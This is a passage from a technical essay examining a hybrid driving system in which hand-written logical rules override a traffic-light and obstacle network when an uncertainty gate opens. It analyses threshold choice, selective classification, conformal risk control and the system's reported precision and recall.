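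An engineer could add "there is an exit ahead" as a third exception, but drivers also change lane together where a lane ends, behind a slow lorry, or to let an ambulance pass. Each new exception needs a detector, and under negation as failure a missed detection brings the false alarm back. For instance, if the perception system misses a junction, the rules treat an ordinary lane change before a turn as evidence of a hidden obstacle.

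Exceptions also make the rule miss real obstacles. As printed, the rule does not fire if the facts for the frame contain a junction anywhere. A car that has broken down 30 metres before a crossroads could make a whole queue change lane without triggering the rule. The junction is again a weak exception because it offers another explanation for the lane change but does not show that the road is clear.

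The grouping distance may cause more misses. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.7 metres in about a fifth of a second. Human drivers avoiding the same obstacle could easily start their lane changes further apart than that. Simulated cars, which all run the same driving program, are more likely to change lanes at the same point.

Robotics researchers had already used other drivers as a source of information, but with statistics instead of rules. *People as Sensors* (2017) used data from people in a driving simulator to model how drivers react to pedestrians. The model can then use another car's motion to infer a pedestrian hidden from the ego vehicle. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) adds that one behaviour can fit several scenes, since a car may drive the same way whether it is following traffic or has an open road ahead. Its method therefore learns several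 possible maps of the hidden area for each driver and combines the evidence from different drivers. At the motorway exit, this approach could keep both "obstacle" and "exit" as possibilities, whereas the Dallas rule returns a single answer.

### When the rules and the network disagree

If the rules and the network give different outputs on a frame where the rules apply, Kimbrell and colleagues always use the rules' conclusion. The rules attach no degree of confidence to it, so a conclusion based on a group of two cars overrides the network just as one based on ten does. The network's uncertainty has no further effect once the rules are called.

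Taken literally, this policy also lets the rules change the network's report from "red" to "not red". Suppose the network correctly reports a red light in an eligible frame, but the program cannot prove that the light is red. Negation as failure treats what cannot be proved as false, so the override would send the car into the junction. The program probably only added reports of red lights, since the published percentages imply that the number of false reports of red did not fall in any recording. That would be the safer design, because a missing proof could then never cancel a warning from the network.

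The paper mentions milder options for future systems. The car could issue a warning with an explanation, suggest a different action, or have the perception model re-examine part of the scene. An explanation is easy to produce because the proof already contains the reason: cars 7 and 9 are crossing, so the light is probably red. A passenger or safety driver could check that explanation by looking out of the window.

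Taking a second look requires a more complex system. Le-Phuoc and Eiter (2020), in *An Adaptive Semantic Stream Reasoning Framework for Deep Neural Networks*, propose rules that switch to a different vision model or sensor while the car is driving. They note that the most accurate object trackers of the time could process only four or five frames a second, but a driving system must respond within 100 milliseconds. Their planner therefore estimates how long each combination of models would take with the current number of objects, and penalises plans that exceed the time limit.

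The position paper cites the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, where the car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly, and argues that switching models or sensors could have prevented the crash. This remains a conjecture because the paper contains no experiments. The benefit of switching also depends on the fault. Another model may do better on an unusual object, but it cannot recover a colour missing from the image.

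### Explaining a car that disappears

Other researchers have used rules to correct perception whether or not it is uncertain. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2020), in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving*, use abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. They write their rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules at once.

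The system keeps a track, or running record, for each object. On every frame, it predicts where each tracked object should appear next and compares the prediction with what the neural detector finds. The solver then matches detections to tracks. If it pauses a track because no detection fits, it must also supply a reason, such as a detector error or another object blocking the view. It favors solutions in which predictions and detections overlap most, and penalizes starting or ending a track.

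One of their examples follows a car that passes behind a bus:

```
Time 235     Prediction: the car should be near the edge of the bus.
             Detections: a person, a bus and four traffic lights, but no car.
             The car's predicted position overlaps the bus.
Conclusion   The car is hidden behind the bus. Pause its track.
Time 268     The detector finds a car again.
Conclusion   The same car has come out from behind the bus. Resume its track.
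```

In another scene, a turning car hides a second one, and the program estimates when and where the hidden car will reappear. If that place is in front of the ego vehicle, another rule issues a warning, which the control system could use to slow down.

The reasoning runs on every frame, and the system infers a hidden object when an expected detection is missing. The detector's confidence matters only as one condition for matching a detection to a track. This catches a failure that an uncertainty gate could miss, since a network may output "no car" with low uncertainty when a bus fills the view. But in these examples the hidden object must have been visible earlier, or there would be no track to explain. An animal that was already behind the bus when the ego vehicle arrived would have no track, whereas the Dallas obstacle rule might infer the animal from drivers swerving around it.

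Suchan and colleagues tested the method on real recordings. For cars in KITTI, the tracking accuracy score rose from 45.7 to 50.5 percent. The tracker confused one object with another 165 times, down from 1,097, and missed 10,439 objects, down from 11,182. False detections rose from 785 to 1,311, so the corrections had a drawback here too.

Reasoning on every frame was fast enough for ordinary streets. With one common detector, the solver handled about 34 KITTI frames a second. In artificial scenes with many overlapping objects, it took 31 milliseconds per frame for 10 tracks, 62 for 20 and 512 for 50. With 100 tracks it took about four seconds per frame, so it would be too slow for a dense crowd.

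### Rules that carry weights

*Plants Don't Walk on the Street* (Adilova, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) uses rules that give probable rather than certain conclusions. The task is image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and the rules help decide whether an object is a pedestrian, a traffic sign or a traffic signal. Under one rule, an object standing on a pavement and close to a traffic signal is probably a pedestrian.

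The rules use Probabilistic Soft Logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Suppose "the object is on a pavement", "it is close to a second object" and "the second object is a traffic signal" each have a value of 0.9. To combine three statements, the logic adds their values and subtracts 2, with a minimum of 0, which gives 0.7. A rule that concludes "the object is a pedestrian" from these statements is fully satisfied if that conclusion has a value of at least 0.7. If the value is only 0.4, the rule falls short by 0.3. The program squares the shortfall and multiplies it by the rule's weight to get a penalty. It then looks for the values that minimize the total penalty across all the rules.

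Training on labelled images sets the weights, which also tests the rules. The team had expected that an object near a traffic sign was more likely to be a pedestrian, but training gave this rule a weight of around 0.00001, and they discarded it. The Dallas rules have no weights, so a poor rule applies in full until an engineer notices the problem.

These rules run without a trigger and score every selected object in every image. The calculation uses the network's score as a starting assumption, so the final class depends on both the network and the rules, and neither overrides the other outright. When Adilova and colleagues added artificial fog, frost, snow or excess brightness to the images, the network's scores fell sharply while the rules' scores barely changed. For traffic signals in frost, the combined scores were higher than the network's alone.

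The rules had an advantage in this test because the object outlines came from the correct labels and stayed accurate however bad the image became. On a real foggy road, the system would have to find a pedestrian before any rule could classify her. The team also chose a small network with limited performance, which made the benefit of the rules easier to see.

Adilova and colleagues suggest also including the network's calibrated uncertainty in the calculation. A label the network is unsure of could then count for less in the combined score, without a threshold at which the rules suddenly take over.

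## How is the threshold set, and how should it be?

Kimbrell and colleagues used a different kind of threshold in each set of gated tests. For traffic lights, they set it at a percentage of the average aleatoric uncertainty over all frames of the dataset. For animals, they compared the epistemic uncertainty with a fixed value. They give neither the percentage nor the fixed value, so readers can't reproduce either gate from the paper alone. The paper links to a public code repository, which may contain both numbers.

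### A percentage of the average

The team calculated the average from the same frames it used to test the gate. A car can't calculate this average during a drive because it doesn't have the later frames yet. The car could use an average from earlier drives or from the last few minutes, but the Dallas results don't show how well either would work.

The effect of the percentage setting also depends on the sign of the score. The printed aleatoric score is minus the top probability, so a smaller percentage gives a higher threshold. If the average score is −0.80, a setting of 90 percent gives a threshold of −0.72, and the gate opens only when the top probability is below 0.72. At 110 percent, it opens below 0.88. At 60 percent, the threshold is −0.48, and the gate never opens because the top probability with two classes is at least 0.5. If the team's code instead uses a positive score, such as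 1 minus the top probability, the same average becomes 0.20. A setting of 90 percent then gives a threshold of 0.18, and the gate opens when the top probability is below 0.82.

The table below shows the share of frames on which the gate opens under each version, for two invented recordings. The top probabilities are spread evenly from 0.96 to 1 in the clear-day recording and from 0.55 to 0.75 in the fog recording.

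| Percentage of the average | Printed score, clear | Printed score, fog | Positive score, clear | Positive score, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 17.5% | 55% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 110% | 100% | 82.5% | 45% | 32.5% |

At 100 percent, the gate opens on half of the frames in each recording, although the network is wrong on only about 2 percent of frames on the clear day and 35 percent in fog, if its probabilities are accurate. At 110 percent, both versions call the rules more often on the clear day than in fog. Only the printed score at 90 percent doesn't call the rules on the clear day. Kimbrell and colleagues write that the gated rules ran on far fewer frames than the always-active ones. This is consistent with a percentage below 100 for the printed score, or well above 100 for a positive one.

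A fixed threshold avoids these problems, since the car can apply it from the first frame and an easy drive doesn't lower it. It also suits rare events. When few frames contain animals, the average uncertainty is close to that of an empty road, so a gate set at the average would open on many empty frames. But someone has to choose the fixed threshold, and choosing it on the test recordings would make the gate look better than it would be on new ones. Kimbrell and colleagues mention no separate recordings for choosing it.

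### Working back from the cost of a mistake

A designer can instead derive the threshold from the consequences of each error. Suppose the network outputs "go" and the rules conclude "red". Let *r* be the probability that the light is red, given both outputs. Keeping "go" has an expected cost of *r* times the cost of a missed red light. Overriding has an expected cost of 1 − *r* times the cost of a false stop. Overriding is therefore cheaper when

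$$
r>\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{miss}}+c_{\text{false}}}
$$

If, for illustration, a missed red is 20 times as bad as a false stop, the system should report a red light whenever *r* exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent, even if the light is probably not red. With a ratio of 5 the threshold is 17 percent, and with a ratio of 100 it is 1 percent. Rabanser (2025), in the University of Toronto doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, notes that how heavily each error should count depends on the application and its users, and that wrong values lead to poorly placed thresholds.

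The network's uncertainty alone does not determine *r*. Let *q* be the network's probability that the light is red. Let *a* be the chance that the rules conclude "red" when the light is red, and *b* the chance that they do so when it is not. If the network and the rules make their errors independently, Bayes' theorem gives

$$
\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{a}{b}
$$

Kimbrell and colleagues put the accuracy of their rules at around 95 percent, with a low of 70 percent. Suppose the rules are equally accurate for red and other lights, and the network is 98 percent sure of "go". If the rules are 95 percent accurate, *r* is 28 percent, far above the limit of 1/21 (about 4.8 percent), so the system should override the network. If they are only 70 percent accurate, the same network output gives an *r* of 4.5 percent, just under the limit, so the system should keep the network's label.

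The gate has to act before it knows what the rules will conclude, and each call may have a cost *k* of its own, in computation or delay. A call pays off when the light is red and the rules catch it, and does harm when they produce a false stop. On a frame labelled "go", the gate should open if

$$
q\,a\,c_{\text{miss}}-(1-q)\,b\,c_{\text{false}}>k
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
q>\frac{k+b\,c_{\text{false}}}{a\,c_{\text{miss}}+b\,c_{\text{false}}}
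$$

This converts directly into a threshold on the network's output. The gate should open when the probability of "go" is below these values:

| Accuracy of the rules | Equal error costs, free call | Missed red 20 times as costly, free call | Missed red 20 times as costly, call costs half a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 97.9% | 94.4% |

If all errors are equally bad and consulting the rules has no downside, the system uses whichever source is more reliable. If missing a red light is much worse than other errors, the system should consult the rules on nearly every frame where the network has meaningful uncertainty. The threshold of 0.72 from the earlier example would then trigger the rules much too rarely.

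On an empty road, *a* is close to zero because the rules depend on other cars. If the rules catch only 2 percent of red lights there, and calling them is half as bad as a false stop, the formula gives a limit above 1, so the system should not call them however unsure the network is. The Dallas system already tracks groups of vehicles continuously, so it could check for a group before calling the rules with almost no extra work.

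The same weighting of errors applies when the network works alone. If a missed red is 20 times as bad as a false stop, the network should report "red" whenever *q* exceeds 1/21, not just when it exceeds 1/2. Kimbrell and colleagues describe their traffic-light baseline as having very high precision and low recall, the pattern that too high a cut-off produces. Lowering the cut-off might have recovered some of the missed lights without any rules, while causing more false stops, but they did not test this.

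The lower cut-off also changes which frames the rules can affect. The network now reports "red" whenever it is less than about 95 percent sure of "go", so a rule that concludes "red" can change the output only on frames where the network is surer than that. A gate at 0.72 never lets the rules override the network on those frames.

This argument requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that 10 percent of the lights given a 10 percent probability of being red are in fact red. It also requires errors in detecting the light to be independent of errors in detecting the crossing cars. The Dallas team added noise only to the light detector, which favours independence, but real rain can obscure the light and the crossing cars at the same time.

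A developer can avoid both assumptions by estimating *r* directly from recordings in which the true colour is known. The estimate is the share of red lights among the frames where the network outputs "go" and the rules output "red", counted separately for different levels of uncertainty. This takes a lot of driving, because even if the light was not red in any of these disagreements, the developer would need 62 independent ones to establish with 95 percent confidence that *r* is below 1/21.

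### Declining to answer

In 1957, C. K. Chow studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a classifier may decline to answer. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount *d* for declining. The expected penalty for answering is 1 minus the top probability, so the classifier should answer only if its top probability is at least 1 − *d*. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0.9.

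In a gated car, "declining" means handing the decision to the rules, which can be wrong. If both kinds of error are equally bad, calling the rules has no other downside, and the rules are right 95 percent of the time, handing over leads to 0.05 errors per call on average. Chow's threshold is then 0.95, the same as in the table above. Chow's rule is optimal if the classifier has the true probabilities, but a network has only estimates of them.

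Selective classification, the modern version of this idea, evaluates a classifier at many thresholds. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Varying the threshold traces a risk–coverage curve, which shows how much accuracy the classifier gains on the inputs it still answers as it hands over more of the others.

In the invented recording used earlier to define precision and recall, the network got 19 of 100 frames wrong. If every wrong frame had a higher uncertainty than every right one, the network could keep 81 frames without an error. If uncertainty had nothing to do with mistakes, the error rate among the frames it kept would be 19 percent wherever the threshold was. Suppose the 80 frames the network is most certain about contain 8 errors, a selective risk of 10 percent. The other 20 frames then contain 11 errors, and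 handing them to the rules improves accuracy only if the rules get more than 9 right.

A curve like this would show how much the Dallas results depend on the unstated percentage. The paper gives one result per recording, so a reader cannot tell whether nearby settings would have done as well.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attribute the gap between a real curve and the ideal one to noise in the data, the limits of the model, too few samples, ranking errors, and problems such as changed conditions. A ranking error occurs when a wrong answer has a lower uncertainty than a right one. The usual ways of calibrating a network do little about ranking errors, because they stretch or compress the scores without reordering them. In the paper's experiments, temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant, improved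 calibration but not ranking.

A gate therefore depends on two properties, which engineers have to check separately. The cost formula requires accurate probabilities, which calibration can improve. The network also has to assign lower confidence to its mistakes than to its correct labels. If it does the opposite, recalibration won't help, and no threshold will separate the two.

Selective classification also has guarantees. Rabanser explains that, given enough independent samples from the same source, a developer can find a gate that keeps the selective risk below one limit and the coverage above another with high probability. But video frames are not independent. A car that waits at a junction for 20 seconds may record hundreds of nearly identical images, which together provide little more evidence than a single image.

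### Learning where the rules are better

The methods above use only information about the network. Learning to defer also accounts for the fallback's reliability. Developers train the gate on examples for which they know the network's label, the fallback's conclusion and the truth. If all errors are equally serious, the ideal gate switches to the fallback whenever the fallback is more likely than the network to be right on that input.

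The network might be 80 percent sure of "go" both when five cars are crossing the junction and when two cars are crossing slowly behind a police officer. An uncertainty threshold would treat these two frames alike, but a trained gate could learn to call the rules only in the first. It could use facts that the Dallas system already has, such as the size of the group and the time since its last member crossed. Collecting the training examples would be easy, since the rules can run on stored recordings overnight.

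The drawback is that the gate learns where one particular set of rules fails. If an engineer adds an exception for motorway exits, what the gate has learned is out of date. The Dallas rules would therefore be harder to edit.

Developers can also train the network to defer well. Rabanser describes Gatekeeper, a training loss that gives a small model high confidence on easy inputs and low confidence on hard ones, so that a larger neural network can handle the hard ones. No one seems to have tried this training with a rule-based program as the fallback.

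### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control chooses a setting that keeps an average loss below a limit *α*. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced it for losses that can only fall, or stay the same, as the setting increases. For a gate, the setting *λ* could be how readily it opens, and the loss could be 1 if the system misses a red light and 0 if it doesn't. The developer collects *n* calibration cases in which the light was red and counts the misses at each setting. The method picks the smallest *λ* for which

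$$
\frac{\text{misses}(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha
$$

Adding 1 counts the next, unseen case as a miss. With 500 cases and a limit of 5 percent, the gate can miss at most 24 red lights during calibration. With 19 cases it must catch every red light, and with fewer than 19 no setting can meet the limit.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the procedure as a search from aggressive settings to conservative ones that stops at the first acceptable value. This works only if letting the rules override the network more often never causes a new miss. That condition holds if the rules can only add reports of red lights, as the Dallas rules probably did, but not if they can also cancel a correct report.

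The method also needs at least one setting that is safe enough. The theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes that the loss falls to zero at the most cautious setting. With the gate fully open, the loss is still above zero because the rules cannot find a red light at an empty junction. If the car misses 8 percent of red lights even when the rules are always active, no threshold on the gate will reduce that to 5 percent. A designer could add settings at which the car treats any light it cannot confirm as red.

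Such a car might meet the limit by stopping far too often, because the loss above ignores false stops. Adding false stops to the loss breaks the condition that it never rises as the gate opens, since a more open gate produces more of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail by an arbitrary amount, up to the largest possible loss. Their remedy is to replace each setting's loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more open one, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives as a formula. If the fully open gate turns a correct "go" into a false stop, that error then counts against every setting, including those at which the gate stays shut. The remedy restores the guarantee, but it may leave no setting that meets the limit.

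*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers a way around this with a proof based on stability, meaning that the chosen setting hardly changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration data. Losses that never rise have this property automatically, and some others have it approximately. A developer who wants to limit the combined cost of misses and false stops could therefore look for a stable way to choose the threshold instead of inflating the loss.

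In all of these versions, the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Consecutive frames are not exchangeable, so each approach to a junction should count as one case. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a system that misses 1 percent of red lights in dry weather and 21 percent in rain meets a 5 percent limit if it rains a fifth of the time.

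### When the slow part is a language model

Several recent driving systems call a slow module only when a trigger fires. This module is a vision-language model, a large neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Because it is not symbolic, these systems provide evidence about when to call a slow module but not about how much logical rules would add.

*FASIONAD* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2024) starts with a fast planner that proposes several paths. A reward model scores each path for safety, comfort, efficiency and economy, giving safety double weight. The system estimates the uncertainty of the reward with a Laplace distribution, whose heavy tails limit the influence of extreme values. It keeps the fast plan if the reward is above a threshold and the uncertainty is low. Otherwise, a language model receives a view from above and the front camera image with the planned path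 drawn on it. The model answers fixed questions about the scene and suggests an action, such as stopping, and the planner revises the path.

This trigger depends on uncertainty about the plan, not about what the cameras detected. If the car misclassifies a red light as green, driving through the junction may still get a high predicted reward.

In *FASIONAD++*, Qian, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured how much the uncertainty trigger reduced calls to the slow model. On the nuScenes recordings, a version that ran the slow model asynchronously, without the trigger, used it 23.08 percent of the time. The version with the trigger used it 8.74 percent of the time, a 62 percent reduction. The collision rate was 0.18 percent for both, and the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's rose only slightly with the trigger, from 0.66 to 0.69 metres. The comparison doesn't show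 that uncertainty is a good way to choose when to call the slow model, because the team did not test a version that called it equally often at random.

It is also unclear how much the slow model helps. The fast planner's collision rate on its own is 0.25 percent in the paper's results table but 0.43 percent in the text. These figures come from recorded drives, in which the planned path has no effect on what happens next. In CARLA, where the car follows its own plans, the system's driving score was 64.83 percent, compared with 64.29 for VAD, an earlier fast planner.

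SIGMA, the system by Chen and colleagues that plans through several versions of a scene before calling a remote model, puts a number on the benefit of a call. The expected planning gain is the average percentage by which the cost of the plan falls between a cautious version of the scene and sampled versions in which the detected objects are in slightly different places. If the cautious plan costs 100 and three equally likely samples cost 100, 100 and 70, the gain is 10 percent. SIGMA calls the remote model only if

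$$
\text{expected gain}-\text{cost of the call}-\text{cost of the delay}>\theta
$$

and only if the reply should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. This has the same form as the cost rule for the Dallas gate, with a better plan in place of a corrected label. The paper gives no value for *θ*, just as the FASIONAD papers give none for their thresholds.

On a 110-metre CARLA route with four unfamiliar objects, SIGMA called the model twice and finished in 22.35 seconds on average. A car that called it every five seconds made four calls and took 24.09 seconds, and one that never called it took 25.94. Part of SIGMA's advantage over the fixed schedule may be luck with timing, since lengthening the fixed interval to 5.5 seconds cut that car's time to 23.53.

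The benefit also depended on the scene. In slower tests with one unfamiliar object, the fixed schedule finished in 44.02 seconds and SIGMA in 44.86. With two objects, SIGMA was faster, at 45.44 seconds against 47.60. The difference was largest at a crossroads with a slow vehicle ahead, where SIGMA made an extra call, overtook the vehicle and finished in 17.28 seconds instead of 23.40.

SIGMA's samples move objects that the car has already detected, but they do not add a missing animal or change the colour of a light. The expected gain can therefore be zero even when the most dangerous error is a missed animal or a misread light. A version for the Dallas gate would have to plan once for a red light and once for a green one, and call the rules only if the plans differed. A car stuck behind a stopped lorry would then skip the call, because both plans would keep it stopped.

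### When conditions change

Before it estimates any gain, SIGMA flags objects that its detector labels with low confidence. Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off on validation images by maximising the sum of the share of unfamiliar objects that the system flags and the share of familiar objects that it leaves alone. If one object in 100 is unfamiliar, maximising this sum means counting one missed unfamiliar object as much as 99 false flags.

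The best threshold on the validation images was 0.80. On test images with different unfamiliar objects, it would have been 0.75. Chen and colleagues take this small shift as a sign that the method is stable. But at 0.80, the share of unfamiliar objects that the system flagged fell from 71 percent on the validation images to 61 percent on the test images, even though both sets came from the same simulated town.

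All of the methods above assume that the calibration data resemble the conditions the car will meet. Rabanser warns that when they don't, a gate may hand over too often or accept inputs it should reject. The uncertainty signal can also fade, as it did in heavy snow in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. The cost rule has a further weakness, because *a* and *b* reflect the behavior of other drivers as well as the program. In a town where many people run red lights, cross traffic is weaker evidence that the car's own light is red, so a threshold set in a town where fewer do would cause too many false stops.

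Conformal risk control also loses its guarantee, because cases from dry and snowy roads are not exchangeable. A developer could calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of weather, but would need at least 19 red lights in each for a 5 percent limit, and many more to allow for any misses. The car would also have to recognise the kind of weather.

Unlike a network alone, a gated system can detect such changes by running its rules on a small random sample of the frames where the gate stays shut, say one in a hundred, and recording disagreements without overriding the network. If the rules and the network disagree more often on those frames than they did during calibration, the threshold, the network or the rules no longer suit the driving conditions.

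## Does the gated layer improve precision and recall?

In the Dallas tests, the gated rules raised recall in all six simulator recordings, by between 15 and 37 percentage points. Precision rose by about two points or less in three of the four traffic-light recordings and was already 100 percent in the fourth. Kimbrell and colleagues report only rates, but the traffic-light rates are exact enough to work out how many frames they were probably calculated from. There are few frames, and most show a red light.

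### A noisy light detector in four towns

The team used one recording from each of four CARLA towns and added noise to the traffic-light detector. They don't say what kind of noise it was or how strong. They scored both the network alone and the hybrid on every frame.

| Recording | Accuracy, network → hybrid | Precision, network → hybrid | Recall, network → hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 64.4% → 95.6% | 93.9% → 96.1% | 61.3% → 98.7% |
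| Town 2 | 61.4% → 83.0% | 97.8% → 98.5% | 57.7% → 82.1% |
| Town 3 | 61.7% → 84.0% | 95.7% → 97.6% | 42.3% → 76.9% |
| Town 5 | 79.3% → 94.3% | 100% → 100% | 78.8% → 94.1% |

The counts are inferred by finding whole numbers that fit all of a recording's rates. In Town 1, the network's recall of 0.6133 is 46/75 and its precision of 0.9388 is 46/49, so it found 46 of 75 red frames and raised 3 false alarms. Its accuracy of 0.6444 fits 58 correct frames out of 90, so the other 12 correct frames were labelled "no red". The hybrid's rates fit 74 red frames found and also 3 false alarms.

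These are the smallest counts that fit. They are inferred, since the paper prints none:

| Recording | All frames | Red frames | Found by network | Found by hybrid | False alarms, network and hybrid alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 90 | 75 | 46 | 74 | 3 |
| Town 2 | 88 | 78 | 45 | 64 | 1 |
| Town 3 | 81 | 52 | 22 | 40 | 1 |
| Town 5 | 87 | 85 | 67 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 346 | 290 | 180 | 258 | 5 |

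The counts reproduce all 32 printed accuracies, precisions, recalls and F-scores, if three were truncated to four decimal places instead of rounded. Doubling every count would give the same rates, so the real recordings may have had more frames.

Over the four recordings combined, recall rises from 62 to 89 percent, while the number of false alarms stays at five. That number is also unchanged in every town, so the rules are unlikely to have removed one false alarm and added another.

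The hybrid caught 78 of the 110 red lights that the network missed, including 28 of 29 in Town 1 but only 19 of 33 in Town 2. Kimbrell found in his earlier tests with always-active rules that the gain depended strongly on how many frames were eligible, which may also explain the difference between the towns. On the 32 frames that the hybrid still missed, either the gate stayed shut or the rules failed to conclude "red". Kimbrell and colleagues don't separate these two causes for traffic lights, although a lower threshold would help only when the gate stayed shut.

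The paper does not report the invocation rate, but the counts also give a lower bound on it. The gate must have opened on every frame that the rules corrected, so it opened on at least 23 percent of all frames, and on at least 31 percent of those in Town 1.

### Mostly red lights

A program that answered "red" on every frame, without using a camera, would have been more accurate than the network in all four towns. It would also have beaten the hybrid in two of them:

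| Recording | Network | Hybrid | Always "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 64.4% | 95.6% | 83.3% |
| Town 2 | 61.4% | 83.0% | 88.6% |
| Town 3 | 61.7% | 84.0% | 64.2% |
| Town 5 | 79.3% | 94.3% | 97.7% |

Red frames are common partly because of how the CARLA simulator runs its lights. According to its documentation page *2nd. Actors and blueprints*, the lights at a junction take turns. One goes through green, yellow and red while the others stay red, and for a short time all of them are red. At a junction with four equally timed lights, each light is therefore red more than three quarters of the time. A car also spends longer in front of a red light than a green one, so a recording made at a steady frame rate contains more red frames.

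Accuracy is a poor measure for such recordings. Balanced accuracy gives red frames and other frames equal weight by averaging the share of each that is labelled correctly. Always answering "red" scores 50 percent. Over all four recordings, the network scores 77 percent and the hybrid 90 percent, so the hybrid does tell red lights from others. But half of the hybrid's score depends on 56 frames without a red light, only two of them from Town 5.

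The shortage of frames without a red light also inflates precision. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the network's very high precision to its very few false positives, but the network could have produced one on only 56 frames, and it did so on 5 of them, or 9 percent. If only a quarter of the frames had shown a red light, and the rates of missed lights and false alarms had stayed the same, the network's precision would have been 70 percent instead of 97, and the hybrid's would have been 77 percent instead of 98.

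This assumes that the rules still add no false alarms, which is the least supported part of the result. If a quarter of the frames had red lights, the hybrid would be less accurate than the network if the rules turned more than about 10 percent of the correct "no red" labels into false alarms. In the Dallas recordings, the rules apparently turned none of the 51 correct "no red" labels into false alarms. If those frames were independent, the true rate would be below 6 percent with 95 percent confidence. If they came from only ten separate moments, it could be as high as 26 percent.

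Frames from one recording are far from independent, and Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) warn in *Beyond Point Estimates* that uncertainty about a performance score is easy to underestimate when the data are clustered or form a time series. For the gain in recall, treating the 290 red frames as independent gives a 95 percent interval of 22 to 32 points. Treating each recording as one observation, with gains of 37, 24, 35 and 15 points, widens the interval to 12 to 44.

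The gain is probably real under these conditions, since even the wider interval is well above zero, but its size is uncertain. Hong and colleagues also show how to use pilot data to decide how large a study should be. A rough calculation of this kind, with the Dallas recordings as the pilot, suggests that measuring the average gain to within five points would take nearly 20 recordings.

### Would "red when unsure" do as well?

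The noisy network's "no red" predictions were wrong on 110 of 161 frames (68 percent), and more than half were wrong in every town. Almost any method that changed those predictions would have found more red lights.

The simplest alternative keeps the gate, removes the rules, and reports "red" whenever the gate opens. With two classes, this is the same as lowering the network's cut-off for reporting a red light. The gate was open on all 78 frames that the rules corrected, so this method would have found at least the same 78 red lights. It might have found more, because it also works where no group of cars is crossing.

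The simpler fallback would raise a false alarm on every frame where the gate opened although the network's "no red" was correct. That could happen on at most two frames in Town 5, nine in Town 2 and twelve in Town 1. Only Town 3, with up to 28, offered many chances to test whether the rules can distinguish a red light from a blurred green one. Kimbrell and colleagues don't report how often the gate opened on such frames, and they don't test the simpler fallback. Their results show that the hybrid corrected many uncertain labels, but not how much of the gain came from reasoning about other drivers.

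### Why precision rose

Finding more red lights usually lowers precision somewhat, because a system that reports red more readily also makes more false reports. In *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025) give the exact conditions under which rules avoid this loss. They study error detecting and correcting rules. A detecting rule erases a network's label when some condition holds, and a correcting rule may then assign a new one. In their example, a network labels a car as both a Toyota and American-made. One rule erases "Toyota" and another replaces it with "Dodge".

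In that method people choose the candidate conditions and an algorithm learns from data which ones to use, whereas the Dallas team wrote its rules by hand. The mathematics applies to both. Take one label, with precision *P* and recall *R*. Let *s* be the share of the label's uses on which the condition holds, and *e* the share of those uses that are wrong. Erasing the label whenever the condition holds gives a new precision *P′*, where

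$$
P'-P=\frac{s}{1-s}\,\big(e-(1-P)\big)
$$

The term 1 − *P* is the label's overall error rate, so precision rises only if the label is wrong more often under the condition than overall. Erasing labels at random removes right and wrong ones in their usual proportion, so precision stays the same on average. The identity follows from counting and does not assume that the errors are independent of the condition.

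In Town 1 the network used the label "no red" 41 times and was right 12 times, a precision of 29 percent. The condition, that the gate opens and the rules conclude "red", held on 28 of the 41 frames. The label was wrong on all 28, so *s* is 28/41 and *e* is 1. The formula gives an increase of 63 points, to 92 percent. A direct count gives the same precision, since 12 of the 13 remaining "no red" labels are right.

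Erasing labels can never raise the recall of the class that loses them. It falls by

$$
R-R'=(1-e)\,s\,\frac{R}{P}
$$

Recall does not fall in Town 1 because none of the 28 erased labels was right. If 4 of them had been right, the recall of "no red" would have dropped from 12 of 15 frames to 8 of 15, and the label's precision would have risen only to 62 percent.

*Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) reports this trade-off in simulated aerial photographs of a city in bad weather. As learned rules could erase more of a detector's labels, precision generally rose and recall fell. A driving system that only erased doubtful labels would have the same problem, but the Dallas layer replaces them. With two classes, replacing a label takes no extra step, since a frame that is no longer "no red" can only be "red".

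Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling cases raises the precision of the class that receives them only if the relabelled cases are right more often than the class's existing labels. The new precision is the weighted average of the two groups' precisions. In Town 1, 46 of the network's 49 "red" labels were right (93.9 percent), as were all 28 new ones, which gives a precision of 74 out of 77, or 96.1 percent.

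The margin was small. If the rules had also produced two false alarms in Town 1, precision would have fallen to 93.7 percent, slightly below the network's own. In each of the other three towns, a single extra false alarm would have been enough to lower it. Recall and accuracy would still have risen substantially, because the three measures set very different standards for the rules:

| To improve | The share of new "red" labels that must be right |
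|---|---|
| Recall | more than 0% |
| Accuracy | more than 50% |
| Precision | more than the network's own precision, here 94 to 100% |

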